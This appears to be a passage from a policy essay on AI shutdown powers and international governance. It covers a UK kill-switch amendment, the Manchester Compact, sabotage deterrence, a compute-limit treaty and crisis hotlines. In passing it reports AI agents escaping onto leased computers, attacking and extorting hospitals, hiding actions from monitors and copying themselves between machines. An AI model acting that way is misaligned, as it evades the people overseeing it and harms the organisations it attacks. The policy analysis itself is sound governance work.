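The amendment goes further than the American AI Kill Switch Act by covering the operators of data centres. It could therefore deal with the agent on leased computers, which the American bill would probably not cover. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days.

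The amendment's trigger is narrower than the American one. A system that only hid an action from a monitor would not meet it. A system still preparing an attack would not meet it either, because the harm to a network must already have begun.

The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the US government's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel told members that Greater London was Europe's largest market for data centres, so a British switch could have been used on many of them. Another Labour member, Chi Onwurah, cited the Fable order as a reason to worry about relying on American suppliers. A foreign government had just shown that it could switch off AI that people in Britain were using, and the British government had no equivalent power.

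In an article for PoliticsHome after the Hugging Face break-in, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the proposal in the autumn. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, did so in early September, calling it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Sobel was also due to introduce a separate bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Such bills rarely become law without government support, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

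The Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI kill switch on 11 September. According to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, it said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told BBC News that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC report, adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

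### How good was the government's reason?

If a dangerous AI system has already spread around the world, even a perfect British shutdown switch would stop only the copies running in Britain. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, and copies running abroad could still attack British hospitals over the internet.

The spokesperson's argument is weaker when the dangerous copies are in Britain, because it was about blocking access to models, while Sobel's amendment was about stopping the computers they run on. Suppose the agent on leased computers is running in a London data centre and extorting money from British hospitals. Shutting down its machines would end the attack without help from any foreign government, unless the agent had already copied itself elsewhere. Even if its victims were in France, only the British authorities could lawfully order the data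 centre's operator to act.

The government evidently thinks some action at home is worthwhile even when a risk comes from abroad. A week before the refusal, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) included a government proposal for "vendor-related directions". These would let ministers order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's products or services, including those supplied from abroad, if they posed a risk to national security. For example, a hospital might have to disconnect a foreign AI model, which would end the model's access to the hospital but not shut it down.

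This proposal also suggests a better defence of the refusal, which is that ministers may not need a dedicated power to order a shutdown. Another part of the bill already lets them give regulated organisations binding directions on national security grounds, and the bill brings data centres into regulation. Even so, Sobel's amendment would have added the equipment, the secure line and the exercises, and a shutdown order is of little use if nobody at the data centre has practised carrying it out.

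A domestic legal power to shut systems down could also help governments act together. Suppose ten countries each host copies of a dangerous system and agree to stop them on the same day. If each has an independent 95% chance of stopping all the copies on its territory, the chance that all ten succeed is 60%. If one country has no clear legal power and its chance is only 50%, the joint chance falls to 32%. In an assurance game, where each country is willing to act only if it expects the others to, the other nine would also have less reason to accept the losses from their own shutdowns. A British law would not make other countries act, but it would make a British promise to join a worldwide halt more believable.

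### The Manchester Compact

Eleven days after the refusal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the prime minister planned to broker an international AI agreement and was presenting Britain as an impartial mediator. In 2027, Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

Burnham gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the "Manchester Compact" would rest on four guardrails:

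1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which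 could help governments that cannot test models themselves.

The first guardrail includes the ability to "step in", but the announcement does not say who would do so, with what legal power, or how quickly. The second would be more useful if it required developers to tell foreign governments too, since the victims of an escaped system may be abroad. None of the four guardrails limits how fast companies develop AI, which may make the compact easier to sign. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so even a stronger text would depend on each member's own laws.

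Britain intends to seek the agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government rejected a national switch because it would not bind other countries. But an international agreement would still need a national law before anyone in Britain could enforce it, so leaving the bill until afterwards could delay enforcement. Parliament could prepare the law while the negotiations continued, and passing it early might even make them easier for a country that wants to lead by example.

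### Three answers to the cross-border problem

Burnham's plan relies on persuasion. Other proposals try to change what countries can safely do, and they differ considerably in what they require someone to detect.

| Proposal | What somebody has to detect | Who has to detect it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence through sabotage | A project that is about to become dangerous | A rival state's intelligence services | Before the project succeeds or escapes control |
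| A treaty agreed in advance | Hidden chips and forbidden training runs | Inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers | Before a forbidden run finishes |
| Binding cooperation after a crisis | That AI caused a disaster, and how | Governments and the public | While people can still recover from it |

### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if the project threatens to give the rival overwhelming power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

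The mechanism starts from the reasons a state has to stop a rival's AI project. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if the project succeeds, and the system may threaten every country if its developers lose control of it. A state that sees such a project coming can begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally use physical attacks. Since every state knows this, none expects to gain from rushing for dominance, and all hold back.

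Deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on detection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a successful dash is worth 10 to a state, a sabotaged one is worth −5, and holding back is worth 0. The state will hold back only if the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. If a rival's sabotage works 80% of the time once the rival has noticed the project, the rival needs more than about an 83% chance of noticing in time. If its chance of noticing is only 50%, the chance of sabotage is 40%, and the dash is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the state goes ahead.

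In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. They can count buildings by satellite and use customs records to help count chips, but a better training method may leave no outward trace. Even OpenAI, which had all the records, took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information.

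That comparison is a little unfair to the strategy, because a spy looking for a bid for dominance does not have to understand what individual agents are doing. Such a bid would probably involve thousands of people and very large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to reveal a good deal, and AI companies have not been hard to break into. But a state would also have to judge when a large project became intolerable. Companies in the United States and China are openly building more capable models, and there is no agreed line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance.

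This uncertainty creates a risk of escalation. A state has to carry out sabotage before the other side's system becomes fully dangerous, on evidence that the other side may dispute, and the victim may regard it as an unprovoked act of war. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams that fell behind sometimes attacked the leading team, which suggests that the threat of sabotage is believable but not that it prevents conflict.

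*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some ways to lower this risk. States could tell each other in advance which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They could also accept some inspections and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help, but they require rivals to communicate and cooperate. Deterrence is attractive mainly because it seems possible without much of either.

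Deterrence also works only by influencing people's decisions. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so a threat of punishment could not have dissuaded anyone. It might have made the company more careful about running the tests, but only if its managers had recognised how dangerous the tests were. Once a system has escaped, sabotaging the original data centre does not stop copies running elsewhere.

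### A treaty agreed in advance

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable general-purpose AI until it can continue safely. People could keep using existing models that inspectors considered safe.

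The draft relies mainly on limits to computing:

- It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.
- Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring.
- It sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what it is doing.

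If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the level at which a run must be declared and about five years to reach the banned level. A hidden group of 1,000 chips could reach the banned level in about a month. The chips would draw only about 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Inspectors would have only weeks to find such a group, so the draft relies on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a practical place to start.

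The register of chips would also help with shutdown. One copy of the open model Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, just over the registration limit, so in principle every machine able to run it would be registered. Officials would know whom to contact at each site. Smaller models could still run on unregistered computers.

Counting chips has a great advantage over the other two approaches, because inspectors can stop a forbidden run without proving that the model would have misbehaved. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. As methods improve, a run below the limit can produce a model that once required a run above it.

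Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can test an idea on a small computer or work it out on paper. Interviews, inspections and whistleblower protections might reveal an organised programme, but probably not a few people working quietly. The ban would also restrict scientists who don't intend to build anything dangerous.

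If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with milder measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could take necessary and proportionate action to stop a project, which might include sabotage or force. The treaty therefore keeps some of the dangers of deterrence. Its advantage is that countries would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, and inspectors could show their evidence before anyone intervened.

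The most serious objection is that the two leading countries, China and the United States, may both refuse inspection. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, says that China cannot agree to let outsiders examine confidential weights and training processes. It also says that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home.

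Better technology might make inspection less intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance while protecting secrets, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch 98% of violations, and three would catch 88%. But much of this technology has yet to be built or properly tested, and a government that wants to cheat will look for a weakness that several of the methods share.

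Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that progress in AI could make the treaty less effective. The second problem became more pressing in 2026. A freeze on training would leave existing models in place, and some open models have copied themselves between computers in tests. A treaty signed now would need to deal with models already in circulation as well as prevent new ones.

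### Preparing to cooperate after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that foresight will produce a binding agreement. They argue that AI governance has failed because the most powerful countries and companies gain from the present arrangement, and that better summits or clearer principles will not change this. A crisis might change it by making inaction worse for them than cooperation. But a crisis would also leave governments very little time, so they should prepare the details of an agreement beforehand.

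Their recommendations concern most of the steps at which the responses in earlier cases went wrong:

- **Texts.** Governments should draft treaties in separate parts that they can adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
- **Triggers and mandates.** National AI safety institutes should have formal authority in a crisis, and governments should decide in advance which conditions activate emergency powers.
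- **Tools.** Responders need ways to shut down models, interrupt dangerous activity and distribute repairs.
- **Contacts.** Officials and technical experts in different countries should know each other and have private channels ready, while companies share more information with governments.

Sobel's amendment defines an emergency and makes exercises compulsory, which is close to what they recommend for a national government. Britain's AI Security Institute could test an escaped model, but the November announcement gives it no power to order anyone to stop the model.

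The case for this approach comes from other fields. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and tightened international rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, they strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues find that such responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning that a worldwide emergency does not guarantee cooperation.

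The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first kept the accident secret. Other countries found out two days later, when radiation that had drifted to Sweden set off alarms at a power station there. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might affect them. Unlike the reactor, an AI system that escapes inside a data centre gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can measure. The first sign abroad may be a cyberattack, and investigators may take a week or longer to trace it.

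The approach therefore assumes a crisis that is large enough to change minds, that people correctly blame on AI, and that leaves them able to respond. The Hugging Face break-in met the last two conditions but did very little damage, and no binding international agreement followed. A much larger accident might produce one, but it might also be impossible to contain.

Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting for a disaster, and the preparations they propose would be useful even if none occurred. But governments can easily use the prospect of a crisis as an excuse to postpone an agreement. A draft treaty also becomes outdated if nobody revises it. One written around the computing limits of 2025, for example, would not adequately cover models that run on ordinary computers.

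### What the United States and China have put in writing

All three approaches depend on two governments that acknowledge the danger of AI but disagree about how to manage it. China's emergency plan of February 2025 covers AI security incidents, and a national AI safety framework published that September lists preventing loss of control among its principles. In July 2025 China also proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai.

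In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the US government told officials to test advanced models for national security risks, include AI in their incident response plans, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, the White House accord on superintelligence set up voluntary checks for six American companies. Both governments have therefore accepted that they need to prepare for AI incidents at home, which gives them something to discuss even while they disagree about international rules.

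Agreements between the United States and China have been narrower. Their officials held the first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This usefully limited one especially dangerous use of AI, but it did not cover what either government should do if an AI system escaped and began attacking computers in both countries.

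Governments could set up an emergency line for this purpose without first settling the disagreement over treaties. Each could name an office that answers at any hour, and they could agree on a short format for the first message: when the attack began, which networks it came from, what the system is doing, and what the sender has already tried. The receiving government could then search its own data centres. States relying on deterrence could also use the line to ask about a suspicious project before sabotaging it, and states with a treaty could use it to make the first report of a violation.

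The line would be most useful before either side knew who was responsible, since RAND's players treated China as an enemy or a necessary partner depending on the answer. But the other government would also have the most reason to distrust a message then, because a state using AI agents to attack its rival could claim that they had escaped. Evidence that the receiver could check, such as network addresses and samples of the agents' code, would be more convincing than an assurance.

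A government may refuse to answer a crisis line. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. An agreement on AI emergencies would need to commit both governments to answering calls even during a political dispute, and regular test calls would show whether they were keeping that commitment.
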